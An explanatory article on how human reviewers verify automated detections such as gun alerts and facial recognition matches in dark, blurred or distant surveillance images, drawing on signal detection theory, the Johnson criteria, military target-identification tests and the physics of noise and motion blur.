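# How well human observers verify automated detections in low-quality images

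## What does a person do when verifying an automated detection?

To verify an automated detection, a person looks at an image that software has flagged and confirms or rejects the software's finding. Security companies do this for guns on school and office cameras, police forces for wanted faces in a crowd, and road authorities for drivers holding phones. The software, called the detector, marks an image, or part of one, as showing a target such as a weapon, a person or a vehicle. A positive output that goes to a person is called an alert, and the person who looks at it is the reviewer.

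Cameras produce far more pictures than people can watch, so software searches them first. A person then judges what the software has detected, because detectors make mistakes that a person would often notice at a glance. The person's accuracy depends a good deal on the picture, and surveillance pictures are often dark, blurred, noisy or taken from far away.

### From camera frame to police dispatch

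In gun detection, the detector first draws a box around any region of a single video frame that resembles the guns in its training pictures, and gives the box a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. Whoever runs the system has set a threshold for this score in advance. *Real-time Object and Event Detection Service through Computer Vision and Edge Computing* (2025) describes the simplest rule, in which a box that scores above the threshold counts as a detection and a box below it counts as unreliable. The developers of that system ruled out a threshold of 0.2 to keep false positives down. A score of 0.8 can be read as an 80% chance that the box holds a gun only if someone has checked the scores against outcomes.

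Raising the threshold removes false alarms (alerts where no target is present) but adds misses (targets that are present but unreported). *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (2026) describes a weapon detector with a fairly cautious setting. On 2,191 test images, about 94% of its detections were correct, and it found about 90% of the weapons. In live use, the system raises an alert only after a detection passes a second, stricter filter on its score and the weapon appears in several frames.

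The alert then appears on a reviewer's screen. At ZeroEyes, a US company that sells gun detection for existing security cameras, the reviewer sees the frame with a green box around the suspected gun and enhances the image to check it, which the company says can take less than a second. The reviewer either presses a "dispatch" button or marks the alert as a false positive. Pressing the button sends the picture and the camera's location to the client's staff and to the police or an emergency call centre, in as little as three to five seconds. ZeroEyes puts catching guns ahead of limiting false positives because its analysts can filter those out.

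Live facial recognition follows the same steps but adds a watchlist of photographs. The College of Policing's *Live facial recognition*, guidance for British police forces, describes how the software finds a face in the video, turns its features into a set of numbers, compares those numbers with the watchlist and produces a similarity score. When a score crosses a set threshold, trained police staff review the alert and decide whether to act. London's Metropolitan Police set the threshold at 0.64 in 2024, according to Biometric Update.

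### The images nobody reviews

Reviewers in these systems see only what crosses the threshold. ZeroEyes' software analyses more than three billion images a day, according to Intel, and people look only at the detections. Software also filters images from Queensland road cameras that check for phones and missing seatbelts. *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (Queensland Audit Office, 2025) reports that the software removed 98.7% of assessments before any human review. For live facial recognition, police guidance tells forces to automatically and almost immediately delete the data of passers-by who match nobody.

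A reviewer can therefore reject the detector's false alarms but cannot catch a gun that the detector missed. The record of reviewed alerts also leaves out these misses, so nobody can use it to work out what share of the targets the system caught.

To find that share, someone has to put known targets in front of the camera. The College of Policing's *Terminology* (2022) describes a "Blue Watchlist", in which officers and staff add their own photographs to the list and walk through the crowd. If ten of them pass the camera and the system raises nine correct alerts, its true recognition rate is 90%. The same document defines the false alert rate as a share of everyone who walks past, which makes the rate very small. The Metropolitan Police reported a false alert rate of 0.0003% from more than three million faces, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. That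 is about ten people, but the rate doesn't show what share of the alerts were wrong.

### Counting right and wrong answers

Psychologists analyse yes-or-no judgements of this kind with signal detection theory, a framework for decisions that rest on imperfect evidence. It starts from a table of counts. Suppose that 400 gun alerts reach a reviewer and that 100 of them really show a gun:

| | Reviewer confirms | Reviewer rejects | Total |
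|---|---|---|---|
| Gun present | 67 hits | 33 misses | 100 |
| No gun present | 63 false alarms confirmed | 237 false alarms rejected | 300 |

The hit rate is 67 out of 100, or 0.67. All 300 alerts in the lower row are false alarms by the detector. The reviewer confirms 63 of them, so the false-confirmation rate is 63 out of 300, or 0.21. This rate replaces the false-alarm rate in the formulas of signal detection theory, which is how often an observer answers yes when there is no target.

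Prevalence is the share of images shown to an observer that contain a target, here 100 in 400, or 25%. It differs greatly from one stage to the next. Almost no frames from an ordinary camera feed contain a gun, but a much larger share of a detector's alerts do. Prevalence in a test can also differ from prevalence in real use. Four-fifths of the images in the weapon-detector test above contained a weapon, so on a real camera the share of detections that are correct would probably be well below 94%.

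Prevalence also makes plain accuracy a poor measure. The reviewer in the table is right on 304 of 400 alerts, or 76%, but someone who rejected every alert without looking would be right on 75%.

Signal detection theory measures a reviewer's performance with two numbers, sensitivity and the criterion, instead of accuracy. Each image gives the reviewer a weaker or stronger impression of a gun. Images with guns give stronger impressions on average, but the impressions from images with and without guns overlap, because some phones look very like guns and some guns are hard to recognise. Sensitivity is how far apart the two sets of impressions are. The criterion is how strong an impression has to be before the reviewer says yes. A reviewer who lowers the criterion will confirm more real guns but also more false alarms. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) point out in *Calculation of signal detection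 theory measures* that the only way to raise the hit rate while lowering the false-alarm rate is to reduce the overlap.

An example in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science shows why the ability to tell old from new needs separating from the readiness to say yes. Two people try to recognise faces they saw earlier. One says yes to 84% of the old faces and 16% of the new ones, and the other says yes to 98% and 50%. Both tell old from new equally well, but the second person is readier to say yes. Their accuracy, averaged over old and new faces, is therefore 74% compared with the first person's 84%, which makes their memory seem worse.

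The formulas are:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here d′ ("d prime") is sensitivity and c is the criterion. The function z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, counted in standard deviations from the middle, so that 0.5 becomes 0, 0.84 becomes about 1 and 0.16 about −1. For the reviewer in the table, z(0.67) is 0.44 and z(0.21) is −0.81. That gives a d′ of about 1.25 and a c of about 0.18. A d′ of zero would mean that the reviewer could not tell guns from other things at all. A positive c means a leaning towards no, a negative c a leaning towards yes. (Some authors leave out the minus sign, which reverses the reading.)

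The alerts in the table are invented, but the two rates come from an experiment. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) showed 801 untrained volunteers pairs of sharp, passport-style face photographs and asked whether each pair showed one person or two. The volunteers did not know what any software had decided. They correctly judged 67% of the true pairs to be the same person. They also judged 8.5% of the false pairs that software would accept only at a loose threshold to be the same person, which gives a d′ of 1.81 and a c of 0.46. They made this mistake with 21% of the closest lookalikes, which software would accept even at a strict threshold, and d′ fell to 1.24 and c to 0.18.

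Edakoth and colleagues take the drop in c to mean that people leaned less towards "different" on the hard pairs, but c can fall even if people keep requiring the same evidence. The volunteers saw the pairs in random order, so they may have used the same threshold throughout. The measure c is the position of that threshold relative to the midpoint between people's impressions of lookalikes and of true matches. When lookalikes seem more like true matches, the midpoint moves towards the true matches and c falls.

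Both formulas assume that the two sets of impressions follow normal curves of equal width, and Stanislaw and Todorov consider the assumption of equal width particularly doubtful. The formulas also can't be used with rates of exactly 0 or 1, which have no finite z. For example, a reviewer who confirms none of twenty false alarms has a false-confirmation rate of 0. Researchers adjust such counts slightly before applying the formulas.

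Pairing a detector with a reviewer has a precedent in medicine. After radiologists were found to disagree over the same X-rays, partly because they used different criteria, they were told to read all the images with a low criterion and then re-examine the positives with a high one. A gun detector tuned to catch everything, followed by a strict reviewer, works the same way.

### Three tasks called verification

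People use the word "verification" for three jobs that draw on different abilities and different information.

One task is to check whether a camera image matches a reference, such as a watchlist photograph, a passport picture, or the registration number that software has read from a blurred plate. Edakoth and colleagues distinguish comparing a face with one stored picture, as at a security checkpoint, from searching for it among many. Searching many pictures makes a lookalike more likely, so the system needs a higher threshold to keep the same risk of a false match. The false matches that still pass are very close lookalikes, the kind on which the study's volunteers did worst.

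Naming an object from one image is a different task because someone checking a gun detection has no photograph of that particular object to compare. The reviewer sees a dark shape in a hand and has to decide what sort of thing it is from a general knowledge of guns, phones and tools. *Accurate and Efficient Two-Stage Gun Detection in Video* (2025) lists low video quality, the small size of the gun in the frame, changing light and the resemblance to other objects as difficulties for software. A person looking at the same frame faces all of these difficulties.

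The person also decides whether to act on a match. This depends largely on facts outside the image, and even a correct match may not call for an arrest. When reporters watched a facial recognition deployment in London in 2026, officers stopped a man after an alert, questioned him briefly and let him go. The Star's *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026) quotes the police explanation that the alert concerned court-imposed restrictions, not an arrest warrant.

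Workflows often combine these jobs. With one press of a dispatch button, a reviewer both identifies the object as a gun and sends the police. A reviewer who thinks the object is probably a phone may still press it, because ignoring a real gun could do so much harm. People do adjust how much evidence they require to the consequences of the decision. In the jury research that Stanislaw and Todorov cite, people needed less evidence to convict when the sentence was lenient. Someone reading a log of dispatches therefore cannot tell how sure the reviewers were.

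### What counts as a poor image

An image is of low quality when it lacks information that the task needs, so a frame that is good enough for counting people may be useless for telling a pistol from a phone. iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC TR 29794-5:2010*, on the quality of face images, lists the properties that matter, among them resolution, contrast, noise, focus, exposure and compression. Five faults recur in surveillance:

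- Too few pixels: the object is so far away, or the lens so wide, that it covers only a small patch of the frame.
- Low contrast: the object and its background have nearly the same brightness, like a black gun against a dark coat.
- Noise: random variation in pixel values, worst in dim light, when the sensor has little signal to work with.
- Blur: movement or poor focus smears edges across neighbouring pixels.
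- Compression: to save storage and bandwidth the camera discards fine detail, and block-shaped marks can appear where the detail was.

Only the first is easy to quantify. ZeroEyes's rule of thumb is that an object must fill at least 0.1% of the frame, in adequate light, for its software to detect it. On a standard high-definition frame of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, that is about 2,070 pixels, or a square of roughly 45 by 45. Camera planners measure detail in pixels per metre at the subject's position. Axis Communications' *Pixel density based on IEC 62676-4:2025* explains the levels in the current surveillance standard. Axis's figures put the lowest level, at which a viewer can tell only whether something is moving, at 20 pixels per metre. Telling people, vehicles and animals apart takes 80, and the most detailed level takes 1,500. At 80 pixels per metre, a 20-centimetre pistol is 16 pixels long.

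Poor image quality impairs both the detector and the person reviewing its detections. The detector gives real targets lower scores, and an operator who lowers the threshold to keep catching them lets more false alarms through. The reviewer must then judge those false alarms from the same poor image. Enlarging or brightening the image can make recorded detail easier to see, but it cannot add detail the camera didn't capture.

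### Automation bias and false reassurance

A reviewer who sees a green box around an object already knows the software's answer. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output instead of examining the evidence oneself. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, explain it with dependent verification, a framework from survey research in which a checker starts from someone else's proposed answer. People accept such answers to save effort or because they rely on a rule of thumb such as "it has been right so far". They may also like or trust the source, and they expect a suggestion to have some logic behind it, even when it is a plain mistake. People who have watched an algorithm fail may instead distrust it, even where it outperforms them.

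False reassurance occurs when the people who receive a reviewer's answer, such as a head teacher or a police officer, gain more confidence in a detection than the reviewer's confirmation justifies. The word "confirmed" encourages this. In British police terms, a facial recognition alert becomes a "confirmed true alert" only after officers have engaged with the person and established who it is, so the confirmation rests on more than the picture. For a gun alert, "confirmed" usually means that someone has looked at the same picture again, yet ZeroEyes tells clients that an alert it passes on "is a real threat that requires a response". False reassurance does not depend on automation bias, because a reviewer who ignores the green box and studies the frame carefully can still confirm a gun from 16 pixels that could equally well be a phone.

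## How much detail does a person need to identify a distant object?

A person needs far more detail to say what an object is than to see that it is there. Engineers who design military cameras therefore separate three tasks. Detection is seeing that something of interest is there. Recognition is telling what class it belongs to, such as tank or truck. Identification is telling which member of the class it is, such as a Russian T-72 tank or an American M60. Most measurements of these tasks come from military laboratories, which have tested people on distant, blurred and night-time images of vehicles since the 1950s.

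### Johnson's bar charts

In 1958 John Johnson, of the US Army's night-vision branch, published the thresholds now known as the Johnson criteria. Because real targets differ in shape, size and contrast, he used a chart of black and white bars as a common measure of detail. *A Survey and Comparison of Various Optical Performance Metrics* (Burgener, 2021) describes his procedure. Johnson varied the distance of a target until an observer could only just do the task. He then put a bar chart in the same view and varied the width of the bars until the observer could only just tell them apart. The number of those bars that would fit across the target was the amount of detail the task required. Johnson counted in cycles, also called line pairs, each consisting of one dark bar and one light bar.

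*History and Evolution of the Johnson Criteria* (Sjaardema, Smith and Birch, 2015) lists Johnson's results. Observers needed about 1 cycle across the target to detect a military object, 4 to recognise its class and 6.4 (± 1.5) to identify it. At each of these thresholds, written N50, a group of observers succeeds half the time. Johnson expected the numbers to change with the viewing angle and the equipment.

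Johnson measured targets across their narrowest dimension, which works poorly for long, low objects such as ships. Army modellers later used the square root of the visible area instead and lowered the thresholds to 0.75 cycles for detection, 3 for recognition and 6 for identification.

A digital camera needs at least two pixels to show one cycle, so six cycles take at least 12 pixels. Burgener cautions that this conversion ignores contrast, haze and blur. An image can have enough pixels on the target and still not show the detail.

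### What happens at twice the distance

In 1974 Johnson and a colleague, Lawson, published a formula for the chance of success above and below the threshold. Sjaardema and her co-authors give it in this form:

r = N / N50

E = 2.7 + 0.7r

P = r^E / (1 + r^E)

N is the number of cycles the camera resolves across the target, and P is the probability of success. When N equals N50, r is 1 and P is one half. The exponent E controls how steeply P changes on either side of that point.

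Suppose that a camera resolves six cycles across a vehicle at 500 metres in clear air. At one kilometre the vehicle is half as wide in the picture, so the camera resolves only three. For identification r is then 0.5 and E is 3.05. Raising 0.5 to the power 3.05 gives about 0.12, and dividing that by 1.12 gives a probability of 11%. The same sum for other distances and tasks gives this table:

| Distance | Cycles across the vehicle | Detection | Recognition | Identification |
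|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 m | 6 | almost 100% | 94% | 50% |
| 1 km | 3 | almost 100% | 50% | 11% |
| 2 km | 1.5 | 94% | 11% | 2% |
| 4 km | 0.75 | 50% | 2% | below 1% |

At one kilometre, nearly all observers can see that something is there, half can tell that it is a tank, and about one in nine can tell what type of tank it is.

The percentages depend on the version of the formula. Burgener pairs the later thresholds with a smaller exponent, E = 1.75 + 0.35r, which raises the probability of identification from 11% to about 21%. Detection stays close to certain and recognition stays at 50%, so the three probabilities remain far apart.

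A detector can therefore be right that an object is present while the reviewer cannot tell what it is. Software's thresholds may differ from a person's, but the reviewer works from the same pixels. This matters for gun alerts because they specify the type of object. A reviewer who can see only that a man is holding something has no basis for confirming or rejecting the alert.

### Pistol or phone

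The number of cycles a reviewer needs to identify an object depends heavily on what it has to be told apart from. If a 20-centimetre pistol has an outline of about 130 square centimetres, the square root of that area is roughly 11 centimetres. On a camera that gives 80 pixels per metre, that is about nine pixels, or at best four and a half cycles. The formula then gives the reviewer an 82% chance of telling the pistol from a phone if that is as hard as telling a tank from a truck, but 28% if it is as hard as telling one tank from another. The thresholds come from vehicles, so neither figure is a forecast for pistols.

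Vollmerhausen and Jacobs (2004), in *The Targeting Task Performance (TTP) Metric*, explain that an analyst cannot say at what range a given sensor lets a soldier identify a T-72 without knowing what else the tank might be. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq used T-72s. Egypt, a US ally, owned both American M60s and Russian T-62s, which look much more like a T-72. A soldier could have told friend from foe at a longer range if the Egyptians had brought their M60s rather than their T-62s.

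The two researchers also measured how lookalikes affect identification. Observers first identified twelve tracked vehicles at a series of ranges. When the researchers removed three vehicles that resembled others in the set, observers scored higher on the remaining nine. A reviewer of gun alerts has to tell guns from whatever else sets off the detector, and a good detector's false alarms are mostly things that look like guns.

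### Why the US Army replaced the criteria

Johnson's method rates a camera by the finest bars a person can see through it at the target's average contrast. Two cameras that show equally fine bars get the same rating, even if one shows larger shapes much more faintly. According to Vollmerhausen and Jacobs, the method worked while cameras were broadly similar, because a camera that showed finer bars usually showed everything else better.

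That link does not hold for digital cameras, because the finest bars they can show depend largely on pixel spacing, which is a poor guide to the quality of the whole picture. Software that sharpens edges can make a target easier to identify without changing the finest visible bars. The criteria also overestimated how well people could identify targets in noisy images.

Vollmerhausen and Jacobs' replacement, the Targeting Task Performance (TTP) metric, takes account of detail of every size. It starts from the contrast threshold function, or CTF, which is the faintest contrast at which a person looking through the camera can still see bars of a given fineness. For each fineness ξ, the modeller divides the target's contrast C by this threshold and takes the square root. Adding up the results over all the bars that the person can see gives the score:

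TTP = ∫ √(C / CTF(ξ)) dξ

V = TTP × √A / R

Here A is the target's visible area, R is its distance, and V is the amount of usable detail on the target. A black gun against a dark coat has low contrast (C), so V can be low even when the gun covers many pixels.

V50 is the value of V at which observers succeed half the time, after correcting for lucky guesses. A higher V50 means a harder task. Vollmerhausen and Jacobs put it at 2 for detecting a vehicle in an uncluttered thermal image and at 14.5 for sorting vehicles into tanks, trucks and armoured personnel carriers. V50 was 23.3 for naming each of the twelve tracked vehicles and 20 for naming the easier nine. Vollmerhausen and Jacobs know of no objective way to find a V50 except by experiment, although an expert can estimate one from similar sets of targets. A V50 for telling pistols from phones would need its own test, using the objects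 that people really confuse.

Correcting for lucky guesses makes a large difference when there are few possible answers. Someone who chooses at random between a tank, a truck and a personnel carrier is right a third of the time. The older recognition threshold of 3 cycles included lucky guesses, and Vollmerhausen and Jacobs calculate that the threshold rises to about 5.4 cycles without them.

The researchers also found that trained observers make mistakes on good images. Some individuals identified every close, clear image correctly, but the average accuracy of the twenty observers levelled off at about 90%. The researchers could not link the remaining errors to image quality, training or apparent motivation, and they did not know whether soldiers make as many in the field. If people who review automated detections are similar, better cameras alone would not remove all their mistakes.

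### People carrying weapons and tools

The army tests most similar to checking a gun alert used people instead of vehicles. For *New Target Acquisition Task for Contemporary Operating Environments* (2010), Boettcher, Leonard and colleagues filmed seven male actors in a field in Maryland, by day and by night. The actors played nine types of people, including a US soldier, a rural insurgent, a local inhabitant, a labourer and a reporter. The fighters carried rifles or shoulder-fired rocket and anti-tank launchers. The others held similarly shaped objects in similar ways, such as a broom, a shovel, a microphone boom, a stack of pipes or a shoulder-mounted camera.

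The team recorded the actors with five sensors and blurred the pictures by six to eleven different amounts, depending on the sensor. The observers were mostly active-duty military personnel. Before the test, they were briefed and had to score at least 95% on unblurred practice videos with a different actor. For the night-vision intensifier, they qualified on visible and short-wave infrared videos. In the test, they chose one of the nine types for each picture, with no time limit.

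Boettcher and colleagues report the results as V50 values. With nine choices and a ceiling of 90%, an observer at V50 picks the right type about 51% of the time.

| Sensor | Video, day | Video, night | Still, day | Still, night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible light | 12 | – | – | – |
| Night-vision intensifier | – | 11 | – | – |
| Short-wave infrared | 11 | 13 | 52 | 50 |
| Mid-wave infrared | 17 | 23 | – | – |
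| Long-wave infrared | 16 | 24 | 63 | 56 |

Observers needed more detail with the mid-wave and long-wave sensors, which show heat, than with the three that show reflected light. Sjaardema and her co-authors cite a researcher who found a similar difference for tanks, with thresholds of 7.5 cycles in visible images and 11.5 in infrared. He suspected that infrared images lose useful details such as paint colour. The higher night-time values for heat images are less certain, because their contrast was outside the model's normal range. With a corrected measure of contrast, the night-time video values fell from 23 to 16 for mid-wave infrared and from 24 to 18 for long-wave, close to the daytime figures.

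The difference between video and stills is much larger. Observers needed two to five times as much detail to identify a person from a still as from a video. In the videos, which lasted up to ten seconds, the actors walked round a small square and showed every side of themselves and the object, while each still showed only the front or the left side. The test doesn't separate the benefit of movement from that of extra views. The person probably has to be much closer to the camera for a reviewer to judge a gun alert from a single frame than from a clip.

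The V50 values do not apply directly to guns, because clothing helped the observers a great deal. Four of the nine types carried the same rifle and launcher, so observers could tell them apart only by clothes and equipment. In a school corridor, the armed person may be dressed like everyone else.

### Faces at a distance

Faces lose detail with distance in the same way. In *Why is it easier to identify someone close than far away?*, Loftus and Harley (2005) wanted to show juries how much an eyewitness could have seen. They describe a trial in Alaska in which a witness was certain he could identify attackers he had watched from about 450 feet (137 metres) away.

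One explanation for why distant faces are hard to identify is that the eye cannot resolve detail finer than a certain angle. For recognising faces, the limit is estimated at about 30 cycles per degree. At 43 feet (13 metres), a face spans about one degree, so the eye can resolve up to 30 cycles across it and loses details smaller than a thirtieth of the face. The limit falls to 7.5 cycles across the face at 172 feet (52 metres) and to three at 430 feet (131 metres), where the eye loses details smaller than a third of the face. *Murder, eyewitness identification and the limits of human vision*, published by innovations-report, quotes Loftus as saying that a person's eyes are no longer visible by 200 feet and the whole head is a blur at 500.

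Loftus and Harley showed 24 observers small pictures of faces on a distant screen. The observers compared each picture with a series of large faces, blurred by different amounts, and picked the one that matched what they could see. The blur they chose increased in proportion to the distance the small picture represented. This suggests that a distant face gives a viewer about the same information as a large, blurred one, which is roughly what a reviewer sees when zooming in on a small face in a surveillance image.

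In a second experiment, another 24 observers watched pictures of 64 celebrities gradually grow larger or sharper, and typed a name as soon as they recognised someone. When they had read the celebrity's name a few minutes earlier, they succeeded with pictures about 25% smaller or 23% more blurred. The pictures were the same, so the improvement came from expectation. Loftus and Harley recorded the point at which observers first gave the right name, so these figures don't measure how often a misleading expectation produces a wrong one.

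Earlier research cited by the two psychologists suggests that detail between about 8 and 16 cycles per face is important for recognition. An eye with a limit of 30 cycles per degree can't resolve any detail in that range beyond about 49 metres. Cameras have an equivalent limit. At 80 pixels per metre, a face is about 18 pixels high, which allows at most nine cycles. A reviewer looking at that image sees about as much facial detail as someone standing 43 metres away. Recognising a celebrity is probably easier than a watchlist check, in which the reviewer usually has only a photograph of a stranger.

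Recognition worsens gradually with distance, so these figures are not sharp cutoffs. PsyPost's *Distance influences accuracy of eyewitness IDs* (2014) summarises research led by James Lampinen of the University of Arkansas, in which accuracy declined steadily as distance grew, while guessing and false alarms became more of a problem.

### What the averages leave out

A V50 or a Johnson threshold is an average for a group of observers, usually trained ones. A large NATO trial shows how much results can vary between individuals and scenes. In 1990, teams from six countries filmed military vehicles in France with thermal cameras at distances of one to four kilometres. Valeton and Bijl (1994, *Target Acquisition*) later showed short clips to observers in a Dutch laboratory and had them choose between six vehicle names.

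Fifteen young men, eight students and seven soldiers, took part in the first experiment after four to five hours of training. To stay in the analysis, an observer had to identify at least 70% of the vehicles at short range and recognise the class of at least 90%. Four of the fifteen failed, as did three of the seven in the next experiment. Valeton and Bijl defended the rule by pointing out that about 30% of army trainees fail the same task. The rule is reasonable for predicting what qualified soldiers can do, but a company would have to screen its own reviewers in the same way before applying these averages to them.

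Even for the selected observers, distance alone poorly predicted how hard a vehicle was to identify. On one route, a particular vehicle was very hard to identify at 2,000 and 3,600 metres but easy at 2,400 and 3,900, because the background changed. Valeton and Bijl compared the results with a standard computer model that used Johnson's approach. On average, the real recognition distances were 1.8 times those the model predicted, but the ratio for individual vehicles ranged from 0.9 to 3.6. A newer version of Johnson's method, which measured targets in two dimensions, lowered the average ratio to about 1.3 but did not narrow the spread. A calculated threshold is therefore useful for comparing cameras, but it is a poor guide to whether a reviewer can identify the object in a particular frame.

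The observers in these identification tests also chose from short, complete lists. Every clip showed one of the listed vehicles or, in Boettcher and colleagues' test, one of nine types of people, and observers could not answer "none of these". Such tests cannot give a false-confirmation rate, because they contain no false alarms. A reviewer of gun alerts has no complete list and has to consider that the object may be something else, such as an umbrella, a drill or a shadow.

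One small exercise in the NATO trial did let observers raise false alarms. The observers used thermal cameras to search for vehicles that had taken cover along a ridge with trees and bushes about two kilometres away. They found only about half the vehicles, and half of their reports were false alarms. Vollmerhausen and Jacobs argue that observers in search experiments need few cycles to detect a target partly because they investigate many things that turn out not to be targets.

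Valeton and Bijl also studied when observers decide that they can identify a vehicle. In some runs the vehicle came closer with each clip. Observers had to name it every time and say whether they could identify it, only recognise its class, or only detect it. Their first claimed identifications were right about 80% of the time, and this figure hardly changed with distance. Observers seem to have waited until they felt sure enough. Individual accuracy ranged from 70% to 93%, and the more skilled observers were not reliably more accurate. Valeton and Bijl attributed the differences to caution, and the civilians were more cautious than the soldiers.

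When observers had to name the vehicle before they felt sure, they were often still right. In some runs they could name it correctly at more than twice the distance at which they were willing to claim an identification. A reviewer who must confirm or reject a single frame immediately is in the same position. The reviewer's answer may be informative, but the reviewer cannot keep its reliability steady by waiting for the target to come closer.

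Confidence is not always a reliable guide either. *Simulated viewing distance impairs the confidence–accuracy relationship* describes experiments in which people saw faces at a simulated distance and later tried to recognise them. Their confidence was a fairly good guide to their accuracy at moderate distances but not at long ones, and warning them that the task was difficult did not solve the problem. The proposed explanation is that a face seen from very far away leaves a vague memory that fits many faces, so a stranger can feel familiar. The effect may be weaker for a reviewer, who has the picture on the screen and doesn't need to remember it. But a dark oblong in someone's hand can also match several objects, and a reviewer who expects a gun may think it closely matches one.

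## How do low light and motion blur limit what people can identify?

Darkness and movement both reduce the detail in a picture, and both problems depend on how much light the camera collects. At night, a short exposure makes the picture grainy, while a long one blurs anything that moves.

### From few photons to a grainy picture

Light reaches a camera as particles called photons, which arrive at random moments. If a patch of the scene sends an average of N photons to a pixel during each exposure, the count in any one exposure typically differs from N by about √N. Engineers call this variation photon noise. The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore N/√N, or √N. The count is typically off by 1% when N is 10,000 and by 10% when N is 100.

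Suppose someone holds a black gun against a dark coat. Each pixel on the coat collects 100 photons on average, and each pixel on the gun collects 80, a difference of 20. The combined noise of the two pixels is √(100 + 80), or about 13, so the difference is only about 1.5 times the noise. In light a hundred times brighter, the difference is 2,000 photons and the noise is about 134, so the difference is about 15 times the noise.

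When people look at a large, even shape, they do something similar to averaging its pixels, and averaging over n pixels reduces the noise by a factor of √n. At 80 pixels per metre, a 20-centimetre pistol covers about 80 pixels, which raises the ratio in the dim scene from 1.5 to about 13. The opening inside the trigger guard covers perhaps four pixels, for a ratio of 3. As a rule of thumb in imaging, people need a ratio of about 5 to see a patch reliably. A reviewer would therefore see a dark shape in the hand but not the details that distinguish a gun from a phone.

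Cameras brighten night pictures by amplifying them, which multiplies the signal and the noise by the same factor. The electronics also add some noise, which matters most when few photons arrive. Noise-reduction software averages neighbouring pixels or successive frames. The result looks cleaner but can contain less information than a grainy picture, because averaging can erase faint detail and leave a trail behind anything that moves.

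### What a faster shutter costs

A camera can collect more light in several ways. A wider lens opening lets more in but keeps a smaller range of distances in focus. Larger pixels each collect more light but show less detail. A longer exposure has no drawback if the scene is still, but it blurs moving objects.

Suppose that a vehicle crosses the view at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), 100 metres from a camera in which each pixel covers an angle of 0.5 milliradian. At that distance one pixel covers 5 centimetres, so the vehicle's image moves 600 pixels per second. This table shows the effect of the exposure time, with light and signal-to-noise ratio given as a share of their values at 1/30 of a second:

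| Exposure | Smear | Light collected | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/30 s | 20 pixels | 100% | 100% |
| 1/125 s | 4.8 pixels | 24% | 49% |
| 1/500 s | 1.2 pixels | 6% | 24% |
| 1/1000 s | 0.6 pixel | 3% | 17% |

The shortest exposure removes almost all of the smear, but it collects only a thirty-third of the light and cuts the signal-to-noise ratio nearly sixfold. The camera still gets enough light in sunshine, but at night a pixel that collected 100 photons in 1/30 of a second would collect only three at the shortest exposure.

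The length of the smear, measured on the object, equals the object's speed multiplied by the exposure time, whatever its distance from the camera. The vehicle smears by one metre in an exposure of 1/30 of a second. Someone walking at 1.5 metres per second moves 5 centimetres in the same time, a quarter of the length of the pistol. A swinging hand moves faster than the body, so an exposure that shows a walking person fairly clearly may still blur what the person is carrying.

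### The detail a smear removes

A uniform smear of length L pixels removes detail that repeats every L pixels, or 1/L cycles per pixel. For example, if a pattern of light and dark bars repeats every 20 pixels and slides sideways exactly 20 pixels during the exposure, one whole light bar and one whole dark bar pass over every point on the sensor. All the points collect the same amount of light, so the bars turn into an even grey.

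The share of contrast that survives at any fineness f is:

M(f) = |sin(πfL) / (πfL)|

Steady motion that blurs an image over a length L erases bars with a spatial frequency of 1/L. Bars twice as coarse keep 64% of their contrast. Finer bars reappear faintly, with at most about 22% of their contrast, and some have light and dark swapped. Bars vanish again at frequencies of 2/L, 3/L and so on.

A 4.5-metre vehicle covers 90 pixels in the example, so a 20-pixel smear leaves dependable detail only up to about 4.5 cycles along its length, compared with up to 45 cycles if the vehicle stood still. The smear runs only in the direction of travel, so the height of the roof and bonnet stays clear while door edges and wheel spokes disappear. With a 0.6-pixel smear, even the finest bars the sensor can record keep 86% of their contrast.

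Sharpening software can strengthen detail that motion blur has weakened, but it also strengthens noise. It cannot recover detail where the blur has reduced contrast to zero.

### Eyes in the dark and eyes at a screen

Someone standing in a dark street faces a different problem from a reviewer looking at a picture of it. In good light, people see with cones, the receptors packed into the centre of the retina, which provide colour and fine detail. In near darkness, they depend on rods. The retina pools the signals of many rods, which makes faint light visible but loses detail, and its very centre has no rods. Rods also need about half an hour in the dark to work at their best.

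A reviewer at a bright screen sees with cone cells, so the darkness of the scene matters only through its effect on the camera. A camera can record things a bystander could not see if it has a wide aperture and a long exposure, or miss things the bystander saw easily if the aperture is small and the exposure short. The brightness of the picture doesn't reliably show which happened, because automatic amplification can make a scene filmed at midnight look like dusk.

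### Image intensifiers and thermal cameras

An image intensifier, the device in most night-vision goggles, amplifies the faint visible and near-infrared light from the moon, stars and street lamps. This light releases electrons from a plate, a high voltage multiplies them, and they light up a small screen. Since the device shows reflected light, paint and lettering can remain visible if they contrast with their background at the wavelengths it detects. Traditional intensifiers show no colour, and the picture sparkles in very low light because amplification can't remove photon noise.

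A thermal camera records the infrared radiation that objects give off, so it needs no light. Warm people and running engines stand out against cool ground. A surface's brightness in the image depends on its temperature and on how readily it emits heat radiation. Red and white paint on the same steel panel usually match closely in both, so a painted word can disappear even when the vehicle is easy to see. Ordinary window glass also blocks the long-wave infrared that many thermal cameras use, which hides anyone behind it. These losses may help explain why observers in the US Army's tests needed more detail to identify people in thermal video than in video made from reflected light.

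Thermal pictures also take practice to read. In the NATO vehicle trial, Valeton and Bijl recorded one observer who was right 69% of the time after a few training sessions and 96% at the end. They also compared three vehicles with and without thermal camouflage. The camouflage made no difference to how well observers did on two of the vehicles but was very effective on the third.

### The World Central Kitchen strike

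On the night of 1 April 2024, Israeli drones struck three vehicles of the aid organisation World Central Kitchen in Gaza and killed seven people. The Israeli military said it had mistaken them for Hamas operatives. Drone operators and brigade staff interpreted the video themselves, and the published accounts mention no automated detector, so the case is evidence of how people interpret night images rather than how they verify automated detections.

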